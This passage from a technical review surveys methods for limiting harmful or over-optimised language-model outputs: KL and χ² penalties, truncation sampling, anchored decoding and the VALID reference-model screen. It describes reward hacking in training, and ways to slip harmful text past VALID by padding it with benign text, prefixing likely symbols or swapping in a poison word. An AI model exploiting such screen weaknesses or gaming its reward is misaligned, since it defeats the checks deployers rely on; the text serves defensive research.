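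*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much more likely training can make a response under each penalty. If rewards range from 0 to R and the penalty has weight λ, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about exp(R/λ) times as likely as it was before training. Adding a χ² penalty lowers the limit to about 1 + R/λ. For R = 1 and λ = 0.05, these limits are about 485 million and 21.

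χPO changes one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats λ log z as the reward for a response, where z is the ratio π/π₀ of the response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting model. χPO uses λ(z + log z) instead, and the extra z acts as a χ² penalty. The theoretical reason for choosing χ² is that it limits the damage from a faulty reward. If the learned reward has a typical error of ε on the starting model's responses, its average error on the new policy's responses is at most about ε√(1 + D_χ²), where D_χ² is the χ² divergence of the new policy from the starting model.

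An example from the paper has four possible answers. The starting model gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of preference pairs in the data. The fourth answer has the remaining probability and is worth 0. With n = 100, there is about a 13 percent chance that the data contain neither rare answer. The learner may then assign the high reward to the wrong rare answer. The table shows the consequences of that mistake with λ = 0.1.

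| Model | Decent answer | Overrated answer | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| After DPO | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| After χPO | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

A different λ helps DPO, but the share it assigns to the decent answer never exceeds about 83 percent in this case. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to prove that DPO can fail at every λ.

They also trained a small language model to summarise text and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline. With λ at 0.05 and one pass through the data, χPO won 56.5 percent of comparisons and DPO won 55.8 percent, a difference within the noise. After four passes, χPO won 48.0 percent and DPO 38.0 percent. With λ at 0.005 and four passes, χPO won 51.6 percent and DPO 0.5 percent. These tests concern over-optimisation and summary quality, not harm.

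The χ² penalty is still a density constraint, but it keeps rare outputs rare by limiting the ratio of an output's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. With a limit of 21, a harmful answer that the starting model gives once in a billion times could rise to at most 21 in a billion, while one that it gives 1 percent of the time could rise to 21 percent. VALID tests a similar ratio before releasing a completion, but its denominator comes from a model trained on selected data.

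### Successful reasoning and probable tokens

A support constraint can also come from the language model's own probabilities, without a separate dataset. In *Reinforcement Learning with Promising Tokens for Large Language Models*, Pang, Lu and colleagues (2026) allow only the K most probable tokens at each step, as top-k sampling does. Other training methods often generate text under such a restriction but compute the update over the whole vocabulary. Their method, RLPT, stores the allowed set and uses it for the update as well.

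To see whether the restriction excludes good solutions, the researchers ranked each token of successful answers by its probability under the model. The table gives the share of these tokens that were in the allowed set for Qwen3-8B.

| Answers | Maths | Code | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled solutions, top 8 | 97.4% | 96.5% | 95.4% |
| Labelled solutions, top 32 | 99.2% | 97.7% | 98.8% |
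| Model's own successful answers, top 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row is partly circular because a model seldom picks tokens it gives low probability, whether its answer is right or wrong. A screen would need failed answers to contain more improbable tokens than successful ones, but the analysis cannot show this because it covers only successful answers.

The figures for labelled solutions are also less reassuring for whole completions. If each token of a 100-token maths solution had an independent 99.2 percent chance of being in the top 32, all 100 tokens would be in the top 32 only 45 percent of the time. For code, the figure would be about 10 percent. Misses are not really independent, and Pang and colleagues found them mainly at the start of answers and among uncommon symbols. A model can also often reach the same solution in other words. But a screen that rejected a finished text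 for one improbable token could discard many correct answers.

RLPT's effect on accuracy was modest. Over six test sets in maths, coding and telecommunications, it raised the average from 36.2 to 37.9 percent when added to GRPO, a common training algorithm, and from 36.4 to 37.3 percent when added to DAPO, another training algorithm. Some individual scores fell. The ICML 2026 version of *Reinforcement Learning with Promising Tokens for Large Language Models* reports consistent gains over GRPO in maths across repeated runs, and attributes them to using the same allowed set in both phases. Both versions tested task accuracy but not over-optimisation or harm.

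Other studies differ on how much improbable tokens matter. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that these tokens have too much influence on training because they produce large updates. When the model samples a token of probability p, the update to that token's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it is 99 times as large at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.99. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues) argues that training gradually eliminates valuable improbable tokens and that progress stalls as exploration declines.

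*Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) found that in mathematical reasoning, the most probable tokens were mainly operators, brackets and variable names, where one error can ruin a solution. The least probable were mostly general words such as "location", which are easier to replace. These findings may not carry over to harmful text, because a single content word in a recipe can name a poison.

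### A penalty on unusual answers

Over-optimisation can also occur after training. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N offers more good answers but also more bad ones that happen to fool the reward model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty for unusual answers:

$$\text{adjusted score}=\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2.$$

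T is a list of numbers taken from inside the reward model when it processes prompt x and answer y. P is a smaller network trained on typical answers to predict those numbers, so a large error suggests that an answer is atypical. The language model itself generated the typical answers from training questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and nobody had to label them as correct.

With 512 candidates per question, the three ways of choosing gave the following accuracy.

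| Test | Reward alone | Reward and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500, harder maths | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two harder sets, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward worked best. The reward model was so misleading that an answer's typicality predicted its correctness better than its reward did.

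With the penalty, a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format fell from near the top of 1,000 candidates to near the bottom, while a short, correct answer to another question, in the right format, rose. These examples suggest that the penalty detects unusual formats, so a harmful answer in a familiar format might escape it. Larger predictors fit typical answers more closely, with about half the error of smaller ones, but led to slightly worse choices, apparently because they could also predict the features of unusual answers.

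Yu and colleagues measured reward hacking by the accuracy of answers. They expect the method to work for safety too, but did not test it on harmful outputs. The method ranks candidates without rejecting any, so it returns an answer even if all 512 are bad.

### A contrary result

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that starting from a more conservative model can make later reward hacking worse. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on a fixed set of preferences, using KL weights of 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38, where a higher weight is more conservative. They then trained each resulting model on GSM8K questions against an ensemble of three small reward models. To measure hacking, they divided the reward models' average score and the share of correct answers by their starting values, then added up over time the amounts by which the first ratio exceeded the second. The totals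 rose with the KL weight, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

The paper's explanation is that a high KL weight narrows the model's range of responses and pushes its responses into regions where the reward models are uncertain. The measurements support only part of this. Disagreement among the reward models did rise with the KL weight, from 1.80 to 2.09. But the three models had almost the same entropy, a measure of how varied their token choices were, and the most conservative model's responses were slightly closer to the reward models' training data. The paper's proof about entropy also concludes the opposite of the proposition it is meant to establish.

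The measure of hacking is also fragile. The difference was negative most of the time, meaning accuracy had grown more than the reward score relative to the start. In the least conservative run it fell as low as −3 million, which can happen only if one of the starting values was almost zero. The totals exclude all negative stretches. With one total for each of three settings, chance alone would produce a perfect ordering one time in six. The later training also had its own KL penalty, which increased with the same weight, so the runs differed in both phases.

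The experiment is therefore weak evidence that conservative training backfires. It studied over-optimisation rather than harmful outputs, and it tested a KL penalty rather than a support constraint. Sahoo and colleagues are right to distinguish staying close to the starting model from staying where the reward model is reliable. This distinction is also why Dai and colleagues fit their constraint to the reward model's data. Repeating the experiment with BSPO in the later phase would show whether fitting the constraint this way prevents the problem.

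## Truncating the choice of each token

Truncation limits each draw to an allowed set of tokens. Training can make an unwanted token rare, but only truncation can make it impossible to draw. Developers truncate mainly to keep prose coherent, and *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists truncation among the default settings of 10 of the 12 reasoning models it covers.

### Four rules

*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines four common rules by the tokens they keep:

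- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, goes down the ranking until the probabilities add up to at least p.
- Fixed-threshold sampling, or ε-sampling, keeps every token whose probability exceeds ε.
- Min-p sampling keeps every token that has at least a given fraction of the top token's probability.

Suppose a model is writing a recipe and has reached the words "season the soup with a pinch of". The second column gives made-up probabilities for the next token, and the columns after it give the probabilities after truncation.

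| Token | Model | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Threshold, ε = 0.02 | Min-p, fraction 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| salt | 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.526 | 0.505 | 0.526 |
| pepper | 0.25 | 0.287 | 0.263 | 0.253 | 0.263 |
| sugar | 0.12 | 0.138 | 0.126 | 0.121 | 0.126 |
| thyme | 0.08 | 0 | 0.084 | 0.081 | 0.084 |
| saffron | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 0 |
| bleach | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four rules remove "bleach", but three of them also remove "saffron", which is a perfectly good answer.

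Top-p and min-p give the same result here but can differ sharply at high temperatures. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about rainbows that calls for the word "light". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3 percent at a temperature of 1 and 34.4 percent at a temperature of 3. At the higher temperature, top-p allows "water" and "moisture", while min-p allows only "light" and "sunlight".

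Temperature still affects min-p, however. "Bleach" has 2 percent of the probability of "salt", but a temperature of 2 changes that ratio to its square root, 14 percent, so "bleach" passes a min-p test at 0.1. A screen would therefore have to apply its test before temperature is applied. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) avoids the problem by cutting where the sorted scores drop most steeply relative to their range, a point that temperature doesn't change.

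The evidence that min-p improves prose is also weaker than it first appeared. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) found that the original human evaluation had left out a third of the scores, all of them for sampling without truncation.

### The likeness to BCQ

Min-p applies almost the same test as the discrete version of BCQ. Both compare an option's probability with that of the most likely one, and the only difference is that min-p keeps a token exactly on the threshold. With the threshold of 0.3 that Fujimoto and colleagues used, only "salt" and "pepper" would remain. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a much lower threshold, between 0.05 and 0.1.

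BCQ applies the test to probabilities from a model of recorded behaviour, then selects the remaining action with the highest separately estimated value. Min-p applies it to probabilities from the model generating the text, then samples from the remaining tokens in proportion to those probabilities. With a threshold of zero, BCQ becomes Q-learning and min-p becomes ordinary sampling.

Contrastive decoding, an earlier method that Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, is closer to BCQ. It applies the same relative threshold to a strong model's probabilities, then chooses among the remaining tokens by comparing the strong model with a weak one.

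### What truncation recovers in theory

Hewitt and colleagues express their smoothing account as

$$P(v)=\lambda P^*(v)+(1-\lambda)Q(v),$$

where P is the model's distribution for the next word, P* the true one, Q a nearly uniform one and λ a weight close to 1. A word that never occurs in the true distribution gets all its probability from Q. If Q accounts for at most 20 percent of the total and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, that comes to about 0.000004 per word. A word with a much higher probability must belong to the true support.

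By this standard top-p removes too much. After "Donald", GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 removes every alternative. A fixed threshold has the opposite weakness after a word such as "The", when thousands of continuations are reasonable and each has a low probability. Hewitt and colleagues therefore proposed η-sampling, which lowers the threshold when the distribution is more spread out:

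$$\eta=\min\big(\varepsilon,\ \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,e^{-h}\big),$$

where h is the entropy of the model's distribution.

They also show that one bad word can ruin the text that follows. Their simplest model predicts each word from the previous four. Once it draws a word from outside its support, the context no longer matches anything in its training data, and the text turns into nonsense. An offline agent has a similar problem when it reaches a situation that its recordings don't cover.

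This account treats bad tokens as noise. In the soup example, "bleach" has 2,500 times the probability that noise could give it, so it would qualify as genuine, which is right for human writing in general but wrong for a recipe service.

Finlayson and colleagues do not assume that the errors are spread evenly. They assume only that the model gives each token at least a fraction e^−δ of its true probability. Consider a token whose true probability is zero. The other tokens hold all the true probability, so the model must give them at least e^−δ in total, which leaves at most 1 − e^−δ for the false token. Truncating at

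$$\tau=1-e^{-\delta}$$

therefore removes every token outside the true support.

The guarantee requires a high threshold unless the model's probabilities are very accurate. If the model can underestimate a token by a factor of 1.9, the threshold is 0.47 and only "salt" is kept. A threshold of 0.02 would be enough only if the model gave every token at least 98 percent of its true probability. Lower thresholds may work well in practice, but the theorem does not cover them.

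The theorem also does not limit how many true tokens the threshold removes. In the soup example, a threshold of 0.47 removes pepper, sugar, thyme and saffron, which together hold 49 percent of the probability. Hewitt and colleagues note that no rule that removes any tokens is guaranteed to keep the whole true support, because a true token can be arbitrarily rare.

Finlayson and colleagues recover some of these tokens by using the structure of the model's output layer. In a toy case with probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17, they can prove that the third token is genuine but cannot prove that the first is. No threshold could keep the third token and reject the first, because the first is more probable. Even in a simplified form, the check typically adds about a tenth of a second per token.

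### Reading the allowed set from a corpus

*Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* estimates the ideal allowed set using a tree of sentence beginnings built from 6,458,670 English Wikipedia articles. The tree has 31,557,359 leaves and excludes sentences containing proper names or anything else missing from a list of 354,986 words. For a given beginning, the ideal set is the model's top-ranked words, down to the lowest-ranked one that follows that beginning in the tree.

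The study compares the size of a rule's allowed set with the size of the ideal one. If the ideal set has 100 tokens and the rule admits 25, recall is 25 percent and risk is zero. If the rule admits 300, recall is 100 percent and risk is 2, because the excess is twice the size of the ideal set. The researchers tuned each rule to the same average risk over 593 sentence beginnings and compared their average recall. These are the results for Llama-3-70B. Adaptive sampling is a method that tries to preserve the distribution's entropy.

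| Average risk | Top-k | Top-p | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0% (k = 14) | 15.8% (p = 0.57) | 26.3% |
| 5 | 29.5% (k = 60) | 23.7% (p = 0.76) | 35.3% |
| 15 | 35.2% (k = 173) | 33.2% (p = 0.87) | 42.4% |

The ideal set of tokens varies so much in size between contexts that any single truncation setting is far too strict in some and far too loose in others. Even adaptive sampling recovers less than half of the ideal set on average at settings that let in far too many tokens in some contexts.

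These figures probably exaggerate the losses, because one genuine word far down the ranking brings everything ranked above it into the ideal set, whether or not it occurs in the corpus. If Wikipedia contained a soup ingredient that the model ranked below "bleach", then "bleach" would be in the ideal set. The study deliberately excludes this kind of error because truncating a ranking cannot fix it, but a harm screen would need to catch it.

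### The deployed model or a reference model

The four sampling rules use the deployed model's own probabilities. If a user lists bleach among the ingredients and the model then gives "bleach" a probability of 0.70, every rule keeps it because it is the model's most likely token. A reference model trained on tested recipes might still give it a probability of 0.00001. A sampler could use the reference model to determine which tokens are allowed, then sample from them using the deployed model's probabilities. BSPO also relies on a separate model of the data to test whether tokens are supported.

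A lookup in the corpus would serve the same purpose, but examples soon become scarce as the beginning gets longer. The Wikipedia study stopped at a depth of six words for this reason. A reference model can assign probabilities after longer beginnings, but those probabilities depend on what the beginning contains. Once a recipe contains bleach, even a good reference model may assign a high probability to further mentions of it, so the screen is most likely to catch the bleach at its first mention.

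He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, use a reference model more gently. Their aim is to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted books. They pair a "risky" model, trained on all kinds of text, with a "safe" one, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step they look for the distribution p closest to the risky model's distribution p_r that stays within a divergence budget k_t of the safe model's distribution p_s:

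$$\min_p\ \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_s)\le k_t.$$

The solution is a weighted blend,

$$p(v)\propto p_s(v)^{w}\,p_r(v)^{1-w},$$

with just enough weight w on the safe model to meet the budget. No token's probability falls to zero. Where the two models agree, the method saves the unspent budget for later steps. It also starts with a smaller budget if the prompt contains tokens that the risky model finds far more likely than the safe one does, since these suggest a memorised passage. Copying tends to begin early in a continuation, and with the budget used up the first tokens come from the safe model alone.

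The researchers tested six pairs of models on extracts from 16 copyrighted novels. For every pair, the method could close at least 75 percent of the gap in copying between the risky model and the safe one. With Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model, web searches then supported 53 percent of the claims in generated biographies. The figure was 9 percent for the safe model alone and 44 percent for TokenSwap, the best rival method. Generation took about 1.1 times as long as with the risky model alone.

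The budgets for the separate steps add up to a limit on the whole text, but this limit is better at preventing copying than harm. The smallest allowance tested was 0.1 per token, or 20 over 200 tokens. In principle, a total of 20 lets the system always produce a text that the safe model would write once in 485 million attempts. A copied page is far less likely than that under the safe model, so the limit restrains copying, but a short piece of bad advice may be likely enough to be allowed. If the safe model gives each of five words a probability of 2 percent, making them nearly certain uses only 19.6 of the budget, which the system could have accumulated by the end of the text. He and colleagues suggest using the method to enforce safety policies, but their experiments measured copying.

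### Likely words and long texts

A completion can be harmful without containing an unlikely token. "You can safely take twice the dose" may be dangerous advice, but "twice" is common in medical instructions and "the dose" often follows it in warnings. A reference model trained on sound advice could therefore assign a reasonably high probability to every word. A token-level rule would miss the harm in such a case because it checks each token separately, and the harm comes from the sentence as a whole.

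*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) filters tokens by a value estimate instead of their support. One parameter caps the rate of unnecessary interventions. On one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the method traded helpfulness for safety no better than other methods, although its outputs stayed much closer to the original model's. Such a filter needs a way to estimate harm, while a support-based screen is meant to work without one.

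Another difficulty is that longer completions are more likely to contain a removed token. If a rule removes 1 percent of the probability at every step, the chance that an ordinary 200-token completion contains no removed token is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. Truncation also rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens at each step, so the surviving completions become more likely.

| Removed at each step | Completions with no removed token | Increase in their probability |
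|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 98.0% | 1.02 times |
| 0.1% | 81.9% | 1.22 times |
| 1% | 13.4% | 7.5 times |
| 5% | 0.0035% | 28,500 times |

Top-p at 0.95 removes at most 5 percent of the probability per step, and usually less, because the last token admitted usually brings the total above 0.95. A sampler that truncates during generation diverts the other completions to different words, which may be just as good, instead of discarding them. But a screen that rejected any finished text containing a disallowed token would reject 87 percent of completions in the 1 percent case. To reject only 2 percent, the rule could remove only about 0.01 percent per step.

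The last column of the table matters for safety because truncation makes a harmful completion more likely if all its tokens are allowed. When truncation removes 1 percent of the probability at each step, the probability of such a completion rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 7.5 in 10,000. Truncation reduces the overall rate of harm only if removed tokens occur in a larger share of harmful completions than of benign ones.

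Token rules also favour different texts from a rule that rejects whole completions. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes the effects of temperature on single tokens from its effects on whole texts. Suppose half of all completions begin with A and half with B, and a rule removes half the probability after A and none after B. Under token truncation, A still begins half the outputs. If the system rejects every completion that contains a removed token and draws again, A's share falls to a third. A token rule can therefore leave a risky opening as common as before, even when many continuations of that opening are unacceptable.

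### Harm rates under different settings

Several groups have measured harmful or negative output under different truncation settings. All of them truncated using the deployed model's own probabilities, so their results are only indirect evidence about a screen that uses a reference model.

Looser truncation produced more negative text in older models. Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, had GPT-2 and GPT-Neo continue prompts about demographic groups, and used a classifier to find text that portrayed a group negatively. As they raised p for GPT-Neo, the share of such text rose from 14.2 to 34.9 percent for Christians and from 37.6 to 45.5 percent for atheists. Strict truncation therefore reduced negative text about Christians much more than negative text about atheists, which remained common. *Societal Biases in Language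 Generation* (2021) also found more negative text with top-p than with top-k or with methods that search for the most probable text.

Results for newer models conflict. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) sampled 64 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 400 prompts, 100 from each of four safety benchmarks. The rate of successful attacks rose steadily with p on all four benchmarks. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) likewise reports more harmful output at higher p and k, though temperature had a larger effect.

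Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, found that p and k made no significant difference for two DeepSeek reasoning models, while temperature did. With R1-7B, the share of questions for which every sampled answer was safe fell from 30 percent to below 20 percent as the temperature rose to 1.2. *Code Red!* (2025) tuned temperature, top-p, top-k and a repetition penalty to make ten models as harmful as possible on programming tasks, but ten rounds of tuning had little effect.

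One plausible explanation is that truncation helps when a model usually refuses and its harmful answers are rare. Angell and colleagues compared random sampling with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and is therefore the strictest truncation. With one greedy answer per request, all but one of their models gave harmful answers to fewer than 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, between 6 and 60 times as many requests led to at least one harmful answer. Part of that increase comes from having more attempts, but greedy decoding would in principle give the same answer on every attempt. In practice its answers can vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that refusal decisions changed 7.8 percent of the time with greedy decoding (a temperature of zero), against 19.4 percent at a temperature of 1.

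When the most probable answer is harmful, truncation cannot help. Under greedy decoding, R1-7B gave safe answers to only 36.4 percent of the requests in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Strict truncation can also make false answers more common. *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* reports that GPT-2 XL scored 33.8 percent with greedy decoding and 42.1 percent without truncation on TruthfulQA, a test built around falsehoods that people often repeat.

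## Rejecting whole completions by comparison with reference models

A screen can also evaluate the whole completion after the model has finished writing it. Emde and colleagues' chatbot screen, VALID, does this by comparing the probabilities that two models assign to the completion. The deployed model, L, is a large general model, and the reference model, G, is a small one trained only on data from the intended domain, such as medicine.

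### The VALID test

L proposes a completion y in answer to a prompt x. VALID accepts the completion if

$$\log_2\frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)}\le kN,$$

where N is the number of tokens in y and k is a threshold that the designer sets. L has up to T attempts before the system abstains. The logarithm has base 2, so each unit, or bit, stands for a doubling of the ratio. With k at 2, a completion passes if L finds its tokens, on average, no more than four times as likely as G does.

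Emde and colleagues illustrate the test with made-up probabilities. L gives every token a probability of 0.1, while G gives each token 0.05 if the text belongs to the domain and 0.01 if it does not. The table applies these figures to two ten-token answers from a medical chatbot, with k = 2 and T = 1.

| | Medical answer | Tax-fraud answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under L | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Probability under G | about 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻²⁰ |
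| Log ratio per token | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Result | Accepted | Rejected |
| Highest probability of release, for any prompt | about 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁻¹⁴ |

L's own probabilities could not separate the two answers, because they are the same.

The threshold grows with the text's length because the log ratio does. The log ratio rises by about one bit per token for a medical answer and 3.3 bits per token for a tax-fraud answer, so a fixed limit of 15 bits would reject a 20-token medical answer and accept a four-token tax-fraud answer.

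### Why the bound holds for every prompt

The last row of the table comes from a short argument about one particular text y. For any given prompt, y either fails the test or passes it. If it fails, VALID never releases it in answer to that prompt. If it passes, then L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) times G(y), because that is what passing means. One attempt produces y with probability L(y|x), so T attempts produce it with at most T times that probability. Writing M for the whole system, this gives

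$$M(y\mid x)\le 2^{kN}\cdot T\cdot G(y).$$

G scores the answer without the prompt, so an attacker who finds a prompt that changes L(y|x) still cannot change the limit on the right-hand side. For the tax-fraud answer, the limit is 2²⁰ × 10⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴.

The usual attacks make L more likely to write a harmful answer, which therefore also makes VALID more likely to reject it. Asking L to repeat the tax-fraud answer word for word might raise its probability to nearly 1, but the ratio rises too, and VALID rejects the answer. To get it accepted, the attacker needs a prompt under which L gives its tokens an average probability of 0.04 or less, and L then writes the answer about once in 10¹⁴ attempts. Emde and colleagues give the example of "The cow drinks milk", which VALID might reject after an instruction to repeat it but accept after a question about which animal drinks milk, where L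 is less likely to write it.

Raising the number of attempts T from 1 to 10 makes the bound ten times looser, a small change compared with the other factors. In the medical experiments described below, five attempts roughly halved the false rejection rate for thresholds above 2. Extra attempts would not help if L ran at a temperature near zero, because it would keep generating the same answer.

The bound's main weakness is that it applies to one text at a time. A deployer wants to limit the chance of any forbidden answer, which requires adding up the bounds for all of them. Emde and colleagues call this intractable, because the number of forbidden texts grows exponentially with length and nobody can describe the set precisely. They instead use the largest bound among a sample of off-topic texts, which they call a domain certificate. For example, they conclude that a service that handles ten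 requests per second and can tolerate one off-topic answer a year needs a certificate of about 10⁻⁹. This is right for a single forbidden text, but with 10,000 of them the same certificate would allow up to 10,000 times as many failures.

For texts of N tokens, the sum equals 2^(kN) · T times the probability that G itself would write a forbidden text of that length. With k at 2, the factor 2^(kN) is about a million for ten tokens and about 10⁶⁰ for 100 tokens. Unless G writes forbidden 100-token texts less than once in 10⁶⁰ attempts, the limit on the total is above 1 and guarantees nothing. The true rate of forbidden answers may still be low, but experiments have to establish that.

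### Results on medical questions

For the medical version, L was Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and G had 184 million. Emde and colleagues trained G from scratch on PubMedQA, a collection of questions and answers from medical research, and then on L's answers to some of the same questions. Training took about two hours on eight H100 chips. The on-topic test set was PubMedQA's test set of 1,000 question-and-answer pairs. The off-topic set came from SQuAD, a general collection of questions on subjects such as geography, from which the researchers removed the medical categories.

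At the threshold that best separated the two sets (k = 5.35), VALID rejected 99 percent of the off-topic answers and 1 percent of the medical ones. At that threshold, the bound on VALID's probability of giving the median off-topic answer was 10¹⁹ times smaller than L's probability of writing it when given its ordinary prompt. The researchers left out answers that could belong to either set, such as "10 million people every year", and focused on answers of at least ten tokens. Both choices make the sets easier to tell apart, although current chatbots rarely give answers shorter than ten tokens.

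Good separation alone does not give a strong certificate. The researchers had to accept a false rejection rate of 15 percent to bring the bound for every sampled off-topic answer down to 10⁻⁵ with a single attempt.

Screening with VALID lowered the score on the PubMedQA benchmark, where the model answers yes, no or maybe. A question counted only if L chose the right option and VALID accepted the full written answer supplied with the benchmark. The score was 73.4 percent without a screen, 66.7 percent with a certificate of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7 percent with a certificate of 10⁻¹⁰. The stricter certificate therefore removed about a third of the correct answers.

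Emde and colleagues got much worse results when they ran the same test on MMLU exam questions in medicine and related subjects, including anatomy, nutrition and chemistry. The score was 37.1 percent with a certificate of 1, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1, and 14.1 percent with a certificate of 10⁻¹⁰. G assigned the exam answers probabilities between those of PubMedQA answers and those of off-topic text, and many were as low as the off-topic ones. The researchers expect that training G on similar questions would help. Without such training, the screen discards sound medical answers because they do not resemble research abstracts, and the same problem affects benign text in general when it is unlike G's training data.

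G doesn't need to be good at the task. On a toy problem of rearranging characters, a model trained like G produced valid answers 60 to 67 percent of the time, compared with more than 90 percent for L, which is why VALID doesn't use G alone to produce answers. A G with 60 million parameters gave bounds about as tight as the one with 184 million, but a G with 27 million gave clearly worse bounds.

All these rejection rates, including the 99 percent figure, are for off-topic text. They don't measure how well the method detects harm, because an answer about geography is off topic but harmless, and dangerous advice about a drug is on topic. The experiments included no set of harmful medical answers from which to calculate a detection rate for harm.

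### What the comparison misses

The rate is likely to be lower for harm. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that G captures little of a sentence's meaning and usually cannot distinguish similar sentences that mean opposite things. "Take this medicine with alcohol" and "Never take this medicine with alcohol" share most of their words, and a small model trained on sound advice may give both a fair probability. The researchers conclude that VALID probably cannot "align" a model and can only stop it from answering on subjects outside its domain.

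Leaving out the prompt causes a related problem, as with the tax chatbot's advice on showers. Emde and colleagues suggest training L to restate the question in its answer. The answer would then contain the word "shower", and G could give the sentence a low probability.

Averaging over tokens can also hide a single bad word. Suppose a medical answer has 20 tokens and a log ratio of one bit per token, for a total of 20 bits against a limit of 40. Replace one harmless word with the name of a poison to which L assigns the same probability as the original word, but G assigns a probability a million times lower. This adds about 20 bits, and the answer still just passes because the test adjusts for length to be fair to long answers. A token-level rule based on G would almost certainly have removed the word.

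An attacker can also use this slack by padding a harmful answer with harmless text. With the probabilities from the worked example, 90 tokens of ordinary medical text use 90 of the 180 bits that the threshold allows them. The remaining 90 bits cover the excess from 68 tokens on tax fraud, so a combined answer of 158 tokens passes. The bound for that exact text is still tiny, but any of the many possible versions would give the attacker the information.

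Emde and colleagues describe another attack, in which the attacker prompts L to begin its answer with a string of symbols to which G assigns a high probability, and then to explain how to build a bomb. Such a string is hard to find because the attacker sees only whether VALID accepts an answer, not G's probabilities. G is also very unlikely to assign a high probability to the bomb instructions that follow.

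### The same bound in quantilizers

VALID's guarantee is one of a wider family that limits how often a system produces an output relative to a trusted distribution. If a system produces each output at most C times as often as the trusted distribution would, it also produces any set of outputs at most C times as often. The limit therefore applies to the set of harmful outputs, even if nobody has specified in advance which outputs those are. As with the χ² penalty, the protection is weaker if the trusted distribution is more likely to produce harmful outputs.

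Jessica Taylor used a bound of this kind in a 2016 workshop paper on "quantilizers", an alternative to AI systems that always choose the action with the highest expected score. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, explains the method. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take, and ranks them by expected score. A 0.1-quantilizer then picks at random from the top 10 percent. Each action in that slice becomes at most ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times the base distribution's, whatever form the harm takes. The limit for a 0.01-quantilizer is 100 times.

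Suppose a human trader would crash the market once in ten million decisions. A 0.1-quantilizer based on the trader would do so at most once in a million. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action could do it every time if its score counted profits but not crashes. Like a quantilizer, best-of-N selection limits how much more likely an answer can become. It can make an answer at most N times as likely as it is in a single draw, because the answer has to appear among the N draws.

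MIRI also reports that the method depends heavily on the choice of base distribution and that, as Taylor showed, quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the limits multiply, so a factor of 10 at each of 20 successive choices allows a factor of 10²⁰ over the whole sequence. VALID's bound grows with length in the same way, since a k of 2 allows a factor of 4 per token.

### The copyright rule behind VALID

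Emde and colleagues took their rejection rule from research on copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to let a model learn from protected works without reproducing them. They compare the model with a "safe" one that never had access to the work in question. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work C, it produces any set of outputs E with probability

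$$p(E\mid x)\le 2^k\cdot \mathrm{safe}_C(E\mid x).$$

Here k applies to the whole output, not to each token. Training a separate safe model for every work would take too much compute, so Vyas and colleagues split the training data into two halves, with each work in only one half, and train a model on each. For any work, one of the two models was therefore not trained on it.

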